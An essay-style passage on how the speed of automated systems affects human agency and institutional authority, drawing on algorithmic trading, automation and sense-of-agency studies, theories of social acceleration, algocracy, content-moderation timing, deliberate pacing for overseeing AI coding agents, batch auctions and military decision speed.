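A batsman has trained his own reflexes over years of practice. They serve his goals, since he swings to score or to avoid getting out, and they improve as he sees where the ball went and adjusts. A market of competing algorithms may meet none of these conditions. Firms build the programs in secret and for conflicting purposes, and the combined result of their trading may serve nobody's goal. No single person experiences that result as her own success or failure, so nobody learns from it the way a batsman learns from a mistimed stroke.

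Defenders of the view can reply that a batsman should be compared with one firm and its own program, rather than with the whole market. A batsman controls his own stroke, not the match, and he keeps his agency even though the bowler is trying to get him out. No individual controlled the price of a share when traders shouted at each other across a room, either. A firm can train its program on past data, give it the firm's goals, compare its trades with what it was supposed to achieve and correct it. If people at the firm do this well, the program meets all three conditions. It makes little difference that the program is not part of anyone's body, because guidance control already allows a person to take responsibility for a process she did not create.

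This is a good reply, but it supports only the firm's agency over its own orders and leaves the combined result of all the programs outside anyone's agency. Even the firm's agency over its own orders depends a lot on how often people correct the program. A batsman may have half a minute to think between balls, and in that time a fast trading program can repeat the same mistake millions of times.

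People can also learn more reliably from experience in cricket than in automated trading. Gravity affects the ball the same way every day, so what a batsman learns remains useful. But a trading program competes against rivals that other firms keep changing, so a correction that worked last month may do harm this month. Profit is not always a good guide either. If a program makes money by doing something its owners would reject on reflection, a manager who looks only at the daily profit will reinforce that behavior.

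The comparison with skill therefore works best for a program that does one familiar job in a stable setting, under people who examine what it does as well as what it earns. It works less well when the setting changes faster than those people can learn, or as the program does more between reviews. Neither limit comes from people being unaware of each decision, so the view still holds, but both show how much people have to do before and after the decisions to keep their agency over them.

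### Feeling in control in a flight simulator

The sense of agency is the feeling of causing an event, as distinct from actually causing it. Researchers can ask people about this feeling directly or measure it indirectly through intentional binding. This is people's tendency to judge the same interval between a movement and its effect as shorter when the movement is voluntary than when it is involuntary.

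Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used both measures to find out how automation affects the feeling. Thirteen people from a French aerospace laboratory, none with particular expertise in flying, supervised a simulated aircraft. When another aircraft appeared in their path, the computer warned them and somebody or something had to change course. There were four settings:

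| Setting | Chooses the new heading | Enters it | Engages it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least automated | Participant | Participant | Participant |
| Second | Computer | Participant | Participant |
| Third | Computer | Computer | Participant |
| Fully automated | Computer | Computer | Computer |

A message then reported whether the manoeuvre had worked. It came 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds after the command, and participants estimated the delay. After each block of nine trials, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

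With every step towards full automation, participants judged the delay to be longer and gave themselves less credit for the manoeuvre. The two measures were strongly correlated, at −0.84 on average. In the three settings where the participant pressed the button, the press was the same, but it felt less like the participant's own doing when the computer had chosen the heading, and less again when it had also entered it. A person who only approves a recommendation may feel less responsible for the result than one who worked it out, even though both can say no.

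The experiment was small, and each participant's correlation is based on only four points. The fully automated setting had no button press, so participants had to time the delay from a light and a sound, which may explain part of the difference. Automation made no significant difference at the shortest delay. Berberian and colleagues did not test whether people who felt more in control flew the aircraft better.

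A later review, *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* (2019), interprets the finding as showing that automation also weakens people's perception of the link between an action and its effect. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (2021) discusses the worry that operators who no longer feel any agency may be slow to take over when a system fails. It mentions the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 as cases where operators may have been unable to regain control, though neither accident shows that a lost sense of agency was the cause. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* (2023) adds that the feeling depends on how reliable the system is as well as how much of the work it does.

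The feeling of agency also varies with a person's options and place in a chain of command. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (2022) describes an experiment in which people felt more agency when they had more options. In another, people felt less agency when they ordered someone else to act than when they acted themselves. A commander who signs an advance control directive may therefore feel less responsible than she is.

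### Why the feeling can mislead

Someone can be in control without feeling it. The people whose hands followed a jumping target were guiding the movement but had no sense of correcting it. The risk manager feels nothing when her program blocks an order while she is asleep. The feeling of control is a poor guide to whether someone has it, because the feeling depends partly on taking part in an action and noticing its effect, and control exercised in advance may involve neither.

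People can also feel in control when they aren't. In 2006 Emily Pronin, Daniel Wegner and colleagues had participants stick pins in a voodoo doll that stood for another person, who was working with the researchers and then complained of a headache. Participants who had reason to think badly of him were more likely to believe they had caused the headache. Having a thought that fitted the event and then seeing it happen was enough to give them some feeling of having caused it.

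An automated system could produce the same mistake. An operator might press "approve" for each recommendation and hear a confirming tone half a second later. If the system carries out the recommendation whether or not she presses the button, she has no control, but the timing may persuade her that she does. Having her refuse some recommendations would test whether her choice changes anything.

In Berberian and colleagues' simulator, participants felt less in control when they did less, so their feeling was accurate. The researchers warn that the feeling of control often differs from actual control when it is unclear who is acting, as is often the case with automation. They also hope such research will help designers strengthen operators' feeling of control. That feeling will be accurate if designers strengthen it by giving operators a larger part in the decision, but a better-timed tone may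 lead operators to feel responsible for outcomes they could not have changed.

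## The view that speed takes authority away from slow institutions

A parliament needs time to use its authority. Its members have to learn about a problem, hear from the people it affects, argue, vote, and later check whether the law worked. Courts need time to hear both sides. Several writers argue that when events speed up, power moves from such institutions to whoever can act sooner, even if nobody has decided that it should.

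### Virilio on speed and power

The French philosopher Paul Virilio treated speed as an instrument of power. He called the study of speed "dromology", from the Greek word for a racecourse. The Philosophical Salon's *Pure Jet Lag* quotes the best-known line of his book *Speed and Politics*, that "history progresses at the speed of its weapons systems".

On this account, a ruler holds territory by moving troops, orders and information across it faster than an enemy can. Virilio called any path along which these travel a "vector". Illuminations' *Virilio, War, and Technology* explains that vectors include airwaves and military circuits as well as roads. If an enemy acquires faster vectors, the ruler's forts lose much of their value even if they are undamaged. Virilio thought that crowds could use speed too. He saw a revolutionary movement's strength in the street rather than the factory, because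 in the street people stop serving a machine and produce their own movement.

In his late work, Virilio added that uncontrolled acceleration makes people afraid. Karatzogianni and Robinson (2019), in *Virilio's Parting Song*, explain that he thought governments were tempted to manage this fear, which he didn't dismiss as a delusion. Governments had once justified themselves partly by providing social insurance. As globalisation weakened the welfare state, they offered protection from threats to health and security instead. Speed would then harm deliberation by leaving less time for it and by making frightened people more willing to do without it.

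Frieze's *How Philosopher Paul Virilio (1932–2018) Spoke to an Age of Acceleration* reports that Virilio believed technology already moved too fast for political deliberation. This is true of a missile that lands within 30 minutes, since no parliament could debate the response in that time. It is much less obviously true of pensions or school funding. To judge the claim, we need to know which things have sped up and how they affect the institutions that govern them.

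### Rosa's three kinds of acceleration

The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa, in *What Is Social Acceleration?*, says that writers on the subject usually describe one kind of acceleration and mistake it for the whole. Virilio, for example, wrote mainly about technology. Rosa defines acceleration in general as an increase in quantity per unit of time, and distinguishes three kinds:

- **Technical acceleration** is the deliberate speeding up of processes that have a goal, such as transport, communication, production and administration.
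- **The acceleration of social change** means that people's experience goes out of date sooner, so they can rely on it for a shorter time when they decide what to do.
- **The acceleration of the pace of life** means that people fit more actions and experiences into a day, for instance by sleeping less or doing two things at once.

Faster technology ought to slow the pace of life, because it lets people finish the same work sooner. It fails to do so when the amount of work grows faster than the speed of doing it:

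time needed = amount of work ÷ speed of work.

A ministry that learns to draft regulations twice as fast but has to draft three times as many needs 50% more time than before. Rosa cites evidence that people with cars don't spend less time travelling, because they make longer or more frequent trips. He therefore denies that technology alone explains why people feel short of time.

Political deliberation is one of the processes that technology speeds up least. A bill can reach every member of a parliament in a second, but the members still have to understand it and persuade one another. *Social time and the problem of desynchronization* (Rosa, 2012) describes the general problem that some parts of society can speed up more than others. When a fast process depends on a slow one, either the slow one delays it or people bypass the slow one. Rosa thinks this has happened to democracy. In a text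 published by Forum Vies Mobiles, a French research institute, he says that democratic politics no longer sets the pace of social change and has turned to "muddling through", reacting to crises that begin in the economy or in technology.

It is hard to tell how far this has gone. Rosa reports that radio took 38 years to reach 50 million listeners, television 13 years to reach as many viewers, and the internet barely four to reach 50 million connections. But he adds that sociologists have no agreed measure of social change, and these figures show how quickly products spread, not how quickly laws become obsolete. In the research proposal *SLOMODEMO*, van Kersbergen praises Rosa's theory as rich but says it lacks causal and empirical precision.

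### How power could move to the executive

The American political theorist William Scheuerman offers a more specific mechanism. He begins *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed* with a remark that the philosopher John Dewey made in 1935: industrial habits had changed fastest, political relations had followed some way behind, and the law had lagged even more. In *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time*, Scheuerman applies this thought to the separation of powers. With the details that Susser (2022), in *Decision Time*, supplies from the book, the argument goes as follows:

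1. Legislatures are slow for a reason. They deliberate about the future and make general laws that last long enough for people to plan around.
2. The executive is supposed to act quickly.
3. As events speed up, governments worry less about planning for the future and more about managing the moment.
4. Managing the moment is what people expect the executive to do well, so power moves to it from the other branches.

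Suppose a large bank begins to fail on a Friday evening. The finance minister can guarantee its deposits before the bank opens on Monday, while parliament would need weeks to compare the alternatives. When parliament does meet, it can debate the guarantee but can hardly withdraw it without restarting the panic. At the next crisis the ministry has experienced staff and a precedent, so even members who disliked the first guarantee may expect the minister to act alone. The minister now makes a decision that used to belong to parliament, without any amendment to the constitution.

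The shift matters because personal freedom may depend on dispersing the state's authority, an idea Scheuerman discusses in *Time and the Separation of Powers* (2024). Social Europe's *The challenge of instant democracy* draws on his work to argue that governments increasingly sideline parliaments and courts because these institutions slow decisions down, leaving a few politicians to rule by decree.

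The mechanism's weak point is that the executive often decides which events are urgent, and gains power by calling them so. Legislatures can also act quickly when their members want to, and sometimes pass emergency laws within a day. If a minister keeps a plan secret for six months and then gives parliament an afternoon to approve it, the minister has created the shortage of time and is using speed as an excuse for the transfer of power. Scheuerman's argument is most persuasive where waiting would do harm whatever the minister wanted, as in the bank's case. Even there, parliament could have set limits on ministers' powers years earlier.

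### From ministers to machines

If power goes to whoever can act soonest, ministers will presumably lose it in turn to automated systems, which act faster. Robert Hassan argues something close to this in *A Temporalized Internet*. He holds that acceleration has become "an autonomous logic within electronic networks", and that businesses generate it by competing with one another, with little thought for its wider effects. On his account, no office sets the pace. *Network speed and democratic politics* (2008) adds that liberal democracy developed alongside the clock, whose steady rhythm people took for granted for nearly three hundred years.

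Handing a decision from a minister to software differs somewhat from handing it from parliament to a minister, because a minister has the authority of an office and software doesn't. If a tax agency lets a program choose whom to audit, the agency still has the recognised right to change how the program chooses, but it may lose the ability to use that right if its staff can't tell why the program picks one taxpayer over another. If a company owns the program and keeps its workings secret, the company may in effect be making choices that the agency has to answer for.

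The owner of a system can have power over the agencies that use it, whatever the system's speed. Anthropic, for example, could refuse to let its models be part of fully autonomous weapons because it owned them. Speed makes it harder for an agency to stop depending on the owner, because an agency that has come to rely on thousands of decisions an hour can't easily go back to making them by hand.

### Danaher and the threat of algocracy

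John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* examines this dependence in government. He uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions, and so shape and limit what people can do in the decision-making process. The word is meant to be neutral and doesn't imply that machines have seized power. Danaher worries that people might not understand how the government uses their data to make decisions about them. This differs from the familiar worry about privacy because it would remain even if everyone had agreed to hand over their data.

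He models his argument on one by the philosopher David Estlund about "epistocracy", or rule by those who know best:

1. There are standards for judging the results of public decisions that don't depend on how people reached them.
2. In any society, some people are better than others at recognising what meets those standards.
3. If so, decision-making is more likely to be legitimate when those people have most or all of the authority.
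4. Therefore it is more likely to be legitimate when an elite of knowledge rules.

Estlund rejects the conclusion because he thinks a procedure that coerces people must be justifiable to them by reasons they can understand, and they may not understand the experts' reasons. Danaher argues that the same problem arises when a government defers to algorithms for their speed and accuracy. He thinks people must be able to take part in a procedure and understand it for it to be legitimate. Growing reliance on algorithms limits their ability to do both, so it threatens legitimacy even if the decisions get better. He calls this a threat rather than proof of illegitimacy because he thinks results also count, and a large enough improvement might justify some loss of understanding.

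Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse. Software assigns each new item to wherever there is room, so a book may sit beside a saucepan. Workers know that this arrangement saves space and time, but they need the software to plot a route to the items in an order. That may be acceptable in a warehouse, but if a government uses a program to identify likely tax evaders, Danaher says, citizens need to know more than the program's purpose. They need to be able to examine and challenge the factors it uses, though not every line of code.

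Making the program easier to understand would help, but companies and agencies have reasons to keep their methods secret, machine-learning systems are hard to interpret, and each program interacts with many others. Experts who explained the system to citizens and judges would gain the kind of power Estlund objected to. Danaher also considers giving every citizen a software assistant, but he doubts this too, because in the computer-assisted chess of the time, highly ranked players could be at a disadvantage when they second-guessed the machine. If a citizen likewise did best by deferring to her assistant, she would understand no more than before.

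Danaher does not conclude that governments should dismantle these systems. Tax agencies are often short of staff, and a program may find evasion that people would miss. He also discusses legal scholar Tal Zarsky's suggestion that automation could protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias, but warns that programmers can build the same bias into the code.

Danaher's argument is mostly about understanding, and speed is only one of the things that can prevent it. A speed camera can identify a car in a fraction of a second, but the driver knows the limit, could have voted for a party that wanted to change it, and can dispute the fine. A panel of experts that spent a year on each case but could not explain its verdicts would do much worse by Danaher's test. Fast decisions threaten legitimacy when people can neither help make the rule nor contest how officials apply it.

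A reply, *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opacity removes legitimacy only by leading to violations of the public's rights and of the government's duties to the public. The paper also expresses doubt that algorithmic decision-makers are bound by those duties in the relevant sense. But the officials who adopt an algorithm are still bound by them. If an agency owes a taxpayer an explanation for an audit, it still owes one after buying software that can't provide it.

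### Power that nobody has used yet

Someone can lose freedom to a system that has never harmed her. *Freedom, Agency, and Information Technology* (2021), by Alan Rubel and his co-authors, uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of republican freedom to explain why. It describes a woman who may vote only with her husband's permission. He gives it, so nobody interferes with her, but she is still unfree because he could have refused. To be free in this sense, a person must be safe from arbitrary interference even if those with power over her become hostile. It calls the opposite condition domination and argues that algorithmic systems can make domination easier.

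A company that gives a driver all his work through an app can suspend him at any moment, without giving a reason, by changing a setting. Even if it has never done so, he is in the same position as the wife with the obliging husband. He may turn down fewer jobs and complain less to stay in favour, and the company need not know he is doing it.

The argument applies to the company, since a program has no whims for the driver to fear. Automation can even reduce domination. If the company had to publish its rules for suspension, apply them by program and let an independent body hear appeals, the driver might be safer than under a manager who could dismiss him in a bad temper. Power is arbitrary when those who hold it can use it without answering to anyone, whether they act slowly or quickly. But speed does let fewer people use such power against more people. Without the program, a manager who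 wanted to punish ten thousand drivers would need many helpers, any of whom might object, whereas one person with access to the program could do it in a second.

### Making people wait

Virilio's emphasis on speed can hide the power of those who make others wait. Susser's article on the speed of automated decisions summarises the political scientist Elizabeth Cohen's argument that time is a political good. People need time for almost anything they want to do, so rights are worth little to someone who has no time to use them. States also use time to govern. Regular elections set when citizens can remove a government, limitation periods set how long a prosecutor or a victim has to bring a case, and mandatory waiting periods delay access to rights such as abortion.

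A legislature that sets such a period exercises authority over every later case without deciding any of them. Suppose a program stops a family's benefits in one second, the law gives the family 30 days to appeal, and the tribunal takes six months to hear the appeal. The program's speed matters less to the family than the six months without benefits. A law that kept the payments going until the hearing would restore much of the family's power to contest the decision without slowing the program.

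Deadlines can also protect a slow institution from a fast one. Under the US War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president who sends forces into hostilities must tell Congress within 48 hours and normally has to end the operation within 60 days unless Congress authorises it. In 2011 the Obama administration continued its operation in Libya beyond 60 days without authorisation, arguing that it did not amount to "hostilities". The deadline gave Congress an occasion to stop the operation, but stopping it still required Congress to act, which it didn't do.

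### Whether speed has to have this effect

The sociologist Judy Wajcman objects to the idea that technology imposes speed on society. In Susser's summary, she starts from the paradox that people say they are short of time although on average they have more leisure than ever. She argues that people design the demand for speed into their technologies as much as the technologies impose it on them. The race between traders, for example, depends on how exchanges choose to process orders. The political theorist John Keane, in The Conversation's *A new politics of time*, likewise questions the belief that a fast-paced world controls democracies, and argues that politics can change people's sense of time.

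Rosa partly agrees, since he denies that faster machines must lead to faster lives. He also recalls that early railway passengers often fell ill from watching the landscape rush past, yet travellers now find trains restful. Some of today's alarm about speed may fade in the same way. But people adapted to trains by learning to look into the distance, and no similar habit would let a parliament debate a decision made in a few microseconds.

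Wajcman's objection is strong against the idea that speed shifts power by itself. It gives less reassurance to any particular institution, because those who could choose a slower pace may not want to. A government that slowed its financial markets alone might see business move abroad. Governments can still choose a slower pace, but several may have to do so together.

Legislatures govern by passing laws that apply to millions of cases, and by giving police officers, central bankers and ships' captains standing powers to act without asking. They have never governed by following each arrest, loan or collision as it happens. Rosa himself points out that the modern economy could speed up partly because law and other institutions changed slowly. People invest for twenty years only if they expect contracts to mean roughly the same thing at the end. He warns that removing these slow institutions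 for the sake of speed could undermine the growth that depended on them.

A slow institution can therefore keep its authority over very fast decisions, provided it can find out what people and machines have done under its rules and change the rules in time. Acceleration does the most damage to the second condition. If a law takes two years to pass and the systems it covers change every six months, they will have changed four times by the time it passes. The legislature can write more general rules, or let a regulator revise the details every few weeks. But both options give more discretion to someone else, often in the executive, which is the shift Scheuerman feared.

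## The view that decisions should be kept to a pace people can follow

A legislature that can't keep up with the systems it governs could try to slow them down. If people build the demand for speed into their machines, as Wajcman argues, they can also build in a delay. Defenders of this view think each kind of decision has a suitable pace, which people should choose deliberately instead of accepting whatever pace a computer makes possible. They don't usually want everything to go slower.

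Susser points out that many institutions already have rules about pace. The US Constitution promises criminal defendants a speedy trial, even though a longer one might bring out more evidence, partly because defendants may be in jail while they wait. But people expect lawmakers to take their time. So software that helps lawyers search documents faster may improve a trial, while software that sped up lawmaking as much could do harm.

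### A threat that turns out to be a joke

Susser's main example is content moderation, in which websites decide which posts to remove. Suppose someone writes to another user, "You bastard! I'm gonna kill you!!" A filter can block the message in the split second before it appears on other people's screens. Later posts might reveal that the two are friends and that the recipient had lured the sender to a surprise party. But those posts did not exist when the filter blocked the message, so neither a more accurate filter nor a thousand human moderators could have used them.

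Waiting before acting on an apparent threat doesn't always help. Susser admits that friends who understand each other's jokes may never explain them in public. If the threat is real, waiting leaves it in place. Still, a conversation can change direction in ways nobody could predict from its first line, and a quick ban may prevent an apology that would have ended a quarrel.

Susser distinguishes a decision's duration, the time it takes to reach, from its timing, whether it comes before or after the conduct it concerns. Fast programs make it easy to prevent conduct instead of punishing it, as when a bank halts a suspicious payment before the money leaves. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain worries about prevention that nobody can escape, because it locks in the mistakes of badly written rules and adds to the power of governments. It also stops breaches that the supposed victim would have tolerated,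 such as fans sharing a song when their enthusiasm helps to sell it.

How often a system assesses people matters too. An ankle monitor that checks its wearer's location every second instead of every minute does the same job more precisely. But a credit score is meant to sum up a person's conduct over a long period. Credit bureaus once updated scores roughly every month and now adjust them constantly, so a borrower has less chance to make up for a mistake before it counts against her.

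The remaining feature is lived time, or how the speed of decisions feels to the people they affect. Someone who loses a post or a loan needs time to understand why before she can learn from the decision or challenge it. Susser says he can only speculate about these experiences.

### Who pays for a faster decision

Changing the pace of a decision can upset an established norm, as constant credit scoring did. Susser calls this disruption. A change of pace can also alter how much weight an institution gives to competing values, which he calls re-calibration. When Indiana automated its welfare enrolment, the contract made call-centre response time a key measure of performance, but not the accuracy of decisions, which gave staff a reason to close cases too early.

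Making decisions faster sometimes only postpones the work. Social media companies automated moderation and then had to set up slow appeals when users objected to the errors. For example, if a filter removes a million posts in a day and 2 per cent of the removals are mistakes, 20,000 users wrongly lose a post. If a quarter of them appeal and each appeal takes ten minutes, staff need more than 800 hours to hear the appeals, and the other 15,000 users get no hearing.

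Susser's fourth effect, temporal fairness, concerns who gets slower and more careful treatment. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Facebook had an extra layer of human review, known internally as XCheck, for politicians, celebrities and other prominent users. If the software flagged one of their posts, better-trained staff looked at it before the company decided whether to remove it. Ordinary users got a quicker and rougher process. Similarly, American car lenders have installed devices that can disable a car as soon as the borrower misses a payment, mainly in cars bought by people with poor credit.

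Susser offers these distinctions as questions for designers, and he doesn't say how long a moderator should wait. The Facebook case suggests that a large company can use a slower process when it cares enough about the result, but it is much less certain that it could use the same process for every user.

### Pauses that help and pauses that get in the way

A delay can also reduce a person's agency. *Latency and Human Agency* (2026), an article in the journal *Philosophies*, distinguishes three ways in which the timing of a technical system can affect someone who is using it:

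- **Delayed mediation:** the system responds so late that the user has to attend to it instead of her task, for instance by checking whether it registered a command.
- **Immediate mediation:** the system responds quickly enough for her to forget about it, as a musician may forget about a digital instrument while playing.
- **Anticipatory mediation:** the system arranges her options before she has fully decided what to do, as when a search engine completes her phrase.

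No fixed number of milliseconds separates the three, because the difference depends on how well the machine's timing fits the person's. A delay that nobody minds when opening a file could be disastrous for someone steering a vehicle by remote control.

The article uses "human interval" to mean the time in which people can hesitate, interpret and judge. It recommends minimal delay in emergency care, accessibility support and safety-critical work, and says that education, law, collective deliberation and intimate decisions may need deliberate pauses. This is sensible, but a single field may need both speed and pauses. A hospital should act at once when a patient's heart stops, but take its time deciding whether to withdraw treatment. Anticipatory systems also limit what a pause can achieve. If a program gives an official three options, she can use an extra hour to compare them but may not find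 out what the program left out.

In *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development*, Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to AI agents that write software. They define speed as output per unit of time, and pace as how that speed is distributed over time. For example, two agents might each do an hour's work, but one runs straight through while the other stops after five minutes so a developer can check an important choice.

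In their example, an agent chooses an outside component early on, then builds other parts and tests that depend on it. A developer who sees only the finished work can still reject the component, but she may have to redo much of the rest. If she intervenes too early, on the other hand, she may not know enough to judge. Reichel and colleagues would therefore assess a pause by the oversight it makes possible, weighed against its costs in time, attention and rework. If we count only time, a pause is worthwhile when

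chance that it prevents a mistake × time needed to fix the mistake later > time the pause costs.

Suppose a pause takes ten minutes and a mistake would take three hours to fix. If one pause in ten prevents a mistake, each pause saves an average of 18 minutes of repair work and is worthwhile. If only one in fifty does, the average saving is less than four minutes and the pause isn't worthwhile. This comparison only works if people can fix the mistake. If the agent might delete a client's only records, even a small chance of preventing that would justify a long pause.

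Reichel and colleagues base their proposal on 20 academic and informal sources about slowing down software development. Except for those about AI coding, the sources assume that developers write the code themselves and think about the design as they write. An AI agent can produce the code before anyone has thought about the design. The researchers plan to compare deliberate pauses with continuous monitoring and with review afterwards, so they do not yet have evidence that pauses work better.

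### When the slower firm loses

A developer can pause her own agent, but her employer may lose customers to a company that doesn't pause. This pressure is strongest in high-frequency trading. When public news changes the value of a share, any offer to trade at the old price is briefly a bargain. Fast firms race to accept the offer before the firm that made it can withdraw it.

Aquilina and colleagues measured these races on the London Stock Exchange. Their sample contained 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*. Unlike ordinary market data, these records included failed attempts to trade, so the researchers could see the losers of each race as well as the winner.

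The average share in the FTSE 100 index had 537 races a day, or about one a minute, and races accounted for about 22 per cent of trading volume. The usual winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds, so small that in about 4 per cent of races the winner's message reached the exchange slightly after the loser's and was processed first only because of random delays in the exchange's computers. Six firms won 82 per cent of the races.

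An average race was worth only about £2 to the winner, but together the races cost about £5 for every £100,000 traded. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that eliminating the races would reduce the cost of liquidity, which is what investors pay to be able to trade promptly, by 17 per cent. They estimate that such races are worth around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. They extrapolated this figure from nine weeks of trading on one exchange, so it is only a rough guide to the size of the problem.

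The races have probably continued since 2015. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) examines orders that arrive within microseconds of each other on a Chicago futures exchange, and treats races as the leading explanation for the close timing. The exchange's public data do not include the failed attempts that could confirm this explanation.

*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the competition as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting in a way that leaves both worse off when both do it. Suppose two firms compete for £10 million a year in profits from races. They share the money if they are equally fast, and otherwise the faster firm takes it all. Faster equipment costs £3 million a year. The table shows one firm's annual profit in millions of pounds.

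| | Rival stays slow | Rival buys speed |
|---|---|---|
| Firm stays slow | 5 | 0 |
| Firm buys speed | 7 | 2 |

Each firm earns more by buying speed, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore buy it and earn £2 million each, although they would have earned £5 million each if both had stayed slow. If one firm alone had a person review each trade, it would lose the races. A pension fund that holds shares for twenty years doesn't need to race, but it still pays slightly more to trade because others do.

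### How a batch auction removes the reward for being first

In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) argue that the exchange's rules are to blame for the race to trade faster. They found that competition had not made arbitrage opportunities smaller and had only raised the speed a firm needed to exploit them.

Suppose a dealer is offering 1,000 shares at £10.00 when public news raises their value to £10.02. She sends a message withdrawing the offer, and five other firms send orders to buy. Most exchanges handle messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. If all six firms are equally fast, a buyer's order arrives before her withdrawal five times out of six, and she sells the shares for £20 less than they are worth. To cover such losses, she has to charge all her customers a little more.

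In the frequent batch auctions that Budish and colleagues recommend instead, trading would work like this:

1. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, without showing them to anyone.
2. Traders can change or withdraw their orders until the interval ends. The dealer's withdrawal counts even if it arrives after the five orders to buy.
3. The exchange then finds a single price at which the number of shares that buyers want matches the number that sellers offer.
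4. Everyone who bid more than this price or asked for less trades at this price. If there are too many orders at exactly this price, the exchange shares out the trades without regard to who came first within the interval.
5. The exchange publishes the result and carries unfilled orders into the next interval.

If the dealer misses the deadline, the five firms must bid against each other for her shares. They push the price up towards £10.02, so she receives most of the £20 that the fastest firm would have taken. A firm that is seven microseconds faster than its rivals now gains from its speed only if the news arrives so late in the interval that the firm can meet the deadline and its rivals can't. With intervals of a tenth of a second, that happens about one time in 14,000.

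Auctions held every tenth of a second would still be too fast for people to follow, since that is too short even to press a button. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013), an earlier version of the paper, suggested intervals of one second, which is also too short for anyone to consider a trade. Batch auctions would let whoever writes the exchange's rules stop the race, but they would not give a trader control over her program while it is trading.

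Batch auctions may also have drawbacks. In theory, when some investors have private information about a company, dealers can charge a markup even if they compete. Letting traders make their orders depend on the balance of supply and demand would solve this problem, but it would complicate the rules.

Exchanges may not want to end the race for speed. *Liquid Speed* (2019) argues that exchanges can take a share of the fast traders' profits, which gives them a reason to invest in equipment with the capacity to handle sudden bursts of racing. It estimates that as much as 90 per cent of this capacity is idle for 90 per cent of a typical trading day.

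### Speed bumps

Some exchanges have tried a smaller change called a speed bump, which briefly delays messages instead of collecting them in batches. The American exchange IEX delays orders by 350 microseconds, using a long coil of optical fibre. The exchange can use this time to update the prices of certain orders that it manages for customers. But a delay that is the same for everyone doesn't remove the general advantage of being first, because a firm that was seven microseconds ahead of its rival is still seven microseconds ahead afterwards.

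Another speed bump delays only traders accepting an existing offer. A delay of three milliseconds would give the dealer plenty of time to withdraw her offer before the five firms could buy her shares. It would also let her withdraw it when an ordinary investor's order was already on its way, so displayed prices might become less reliable. A batch auction protects her without giving dealers this advantage, because the same deadline applies to everyone.

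Aquilina and colleagues list five exchanges that proposed speed bumps between 2015 and 2019, and report that regulators have not broadly agreed on what, if anything, to do about the races. Their figure of 17 per cent is a calculation of what investors would save if the races ended, and it doesn't show that any particular speed bump or auction would achieve that.

### War has no exchange

A financial exchange can slow all its members at once because their orders pass through its computers, but nobody has that kind of control over two opposing armies. Amoroso and colleagues describe how the fear of falling behind an enemy that uses AI pushes commanders towards deciding in seconds. They recommend a treaty or, failing that, rules in each country's military manuals, and they want designers to slow a system down where the stakes are high.

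A military manual binds only the side that adopts it, so it may leave a commander at a disadvantage, like a firm that stays slow while its rival pays to go faster. How much she loses depends on the decision. She may lose very little by taking an extra hour before bombing a building that will still be there tomorrow, but she could lose her ship by taking an extra minute to respond to an incoming missile. A treaty would bind both sides, though inspectors would find it hard to check how long an enemy's officers had spent on a decision.

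Checking a machine's report of a nuclear launch may use up the time the machine saves, even though a faster machine seems useful for early warning when launch to impact takes less than 30 minutes. Amoroso and colleagues give three reasons why the check would be slow.

Officers can't tell from a program's high average accuracy whether a particular alarm is real. Suppose a program examines 10,000 suspicious signals a year and wrongly reports a launch for one in every 10,000. It would be right 99.99 per cent of the time and still produce about one false alarm a year, while a real attack might never come. Machine-learning systems can also make mistakes that a person would easily avoid, so good results on familiar signals don't guarantee good results on unfamiliar ones. Finally, officers who want to know why the program reported a launch may need a long time to find out, if they can find out at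 all.

A supporter of the technology could reply that officers already have to check alarms from existing sensors. If they can compare the program's report with an independent radar while leaders are still joining the call, the extra check may add almost no delay. An exercise could test this by giving officers the same simulated attacks and false alarms with and without the program, while observers record how much time is left once the officers reach a sound judgment.

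Governments may also be able to give themselves more time without faster detection, because the deadline for retaliating is partly a matter of policy. They can't change the missiles' thirty-minute flight time, but it is a deadline only if leaders believe they must launch before the missiles land. A country whose submarines would survive an attack can wait to see whether the alarm was real.

### What a delay costs

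Some harms happen because nobody acts soon enough. If a bank let every suspicious payment through before a clerk could look at it, the money would often be gone by the time the clerk did. A moderator who waits a day for more context leaves a real threat online that long. People also suffer while they wait in jail for a trial, or go without money until someone decides on their benefits.

An automated system can sometimes take a temporary step at once and give people time to make the final decision. A bank's program can hold a payment immediately and leave a clerk to decide the next morning whether to refuse it. A platform can hide a post for an hour instead of deleting it. An exchange can pause trading in a whole market, as one did briefly during the flash crash of 2010. This works best when people can easily undo the first step. But the delay can still do harm if the payment is a deposit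 due that afternoon or the post is a warning about a fire. The approach doesn't work for a ship's gun facing an incoming missile, because holding fire is itself a decision that nobody can reverse once the missile hits.

### Whether a slower rule can last

A slower rule survives competition if people keep following it when they could gain by going faster. For batch auctions, the best evidence would come from an exchange that ran them for several years alongside rivals with continuous trading. The exchange would have to keep its share of trading, and investors would have to pay less across the whole market, since otherwise the costs might only have moved to other exchanges. Trading firms would also have to spend less on speed. If they spent the same money on getting news a few microseconds before each deadline, they would still be competing on speed.

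The Taiwan Stock Exchange matched orders in batches every few seconds until it switched to continuous trading in 2020. Its experience shows that a large market can use batch trading for years. It is weaker evidence that such a market can withstand competition, because the exchange switched even though it faced little pressure from rivals trading the same shares.

In software, researchers would need to follow companies long enough to see whether those that pause their agents lose customers through delay or gain them because their products fail less often. Peacetime exercises are weak evidence that armies would keep to a minimum review time in war, because officers have no pressing reason to break it during an exercise. Wartime records would be more convincing if they showed that officers kept to the minimum while their superiors were demanding more targets and the enemy had no such rule.

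## Can a person intervene when a machine sets the pace?

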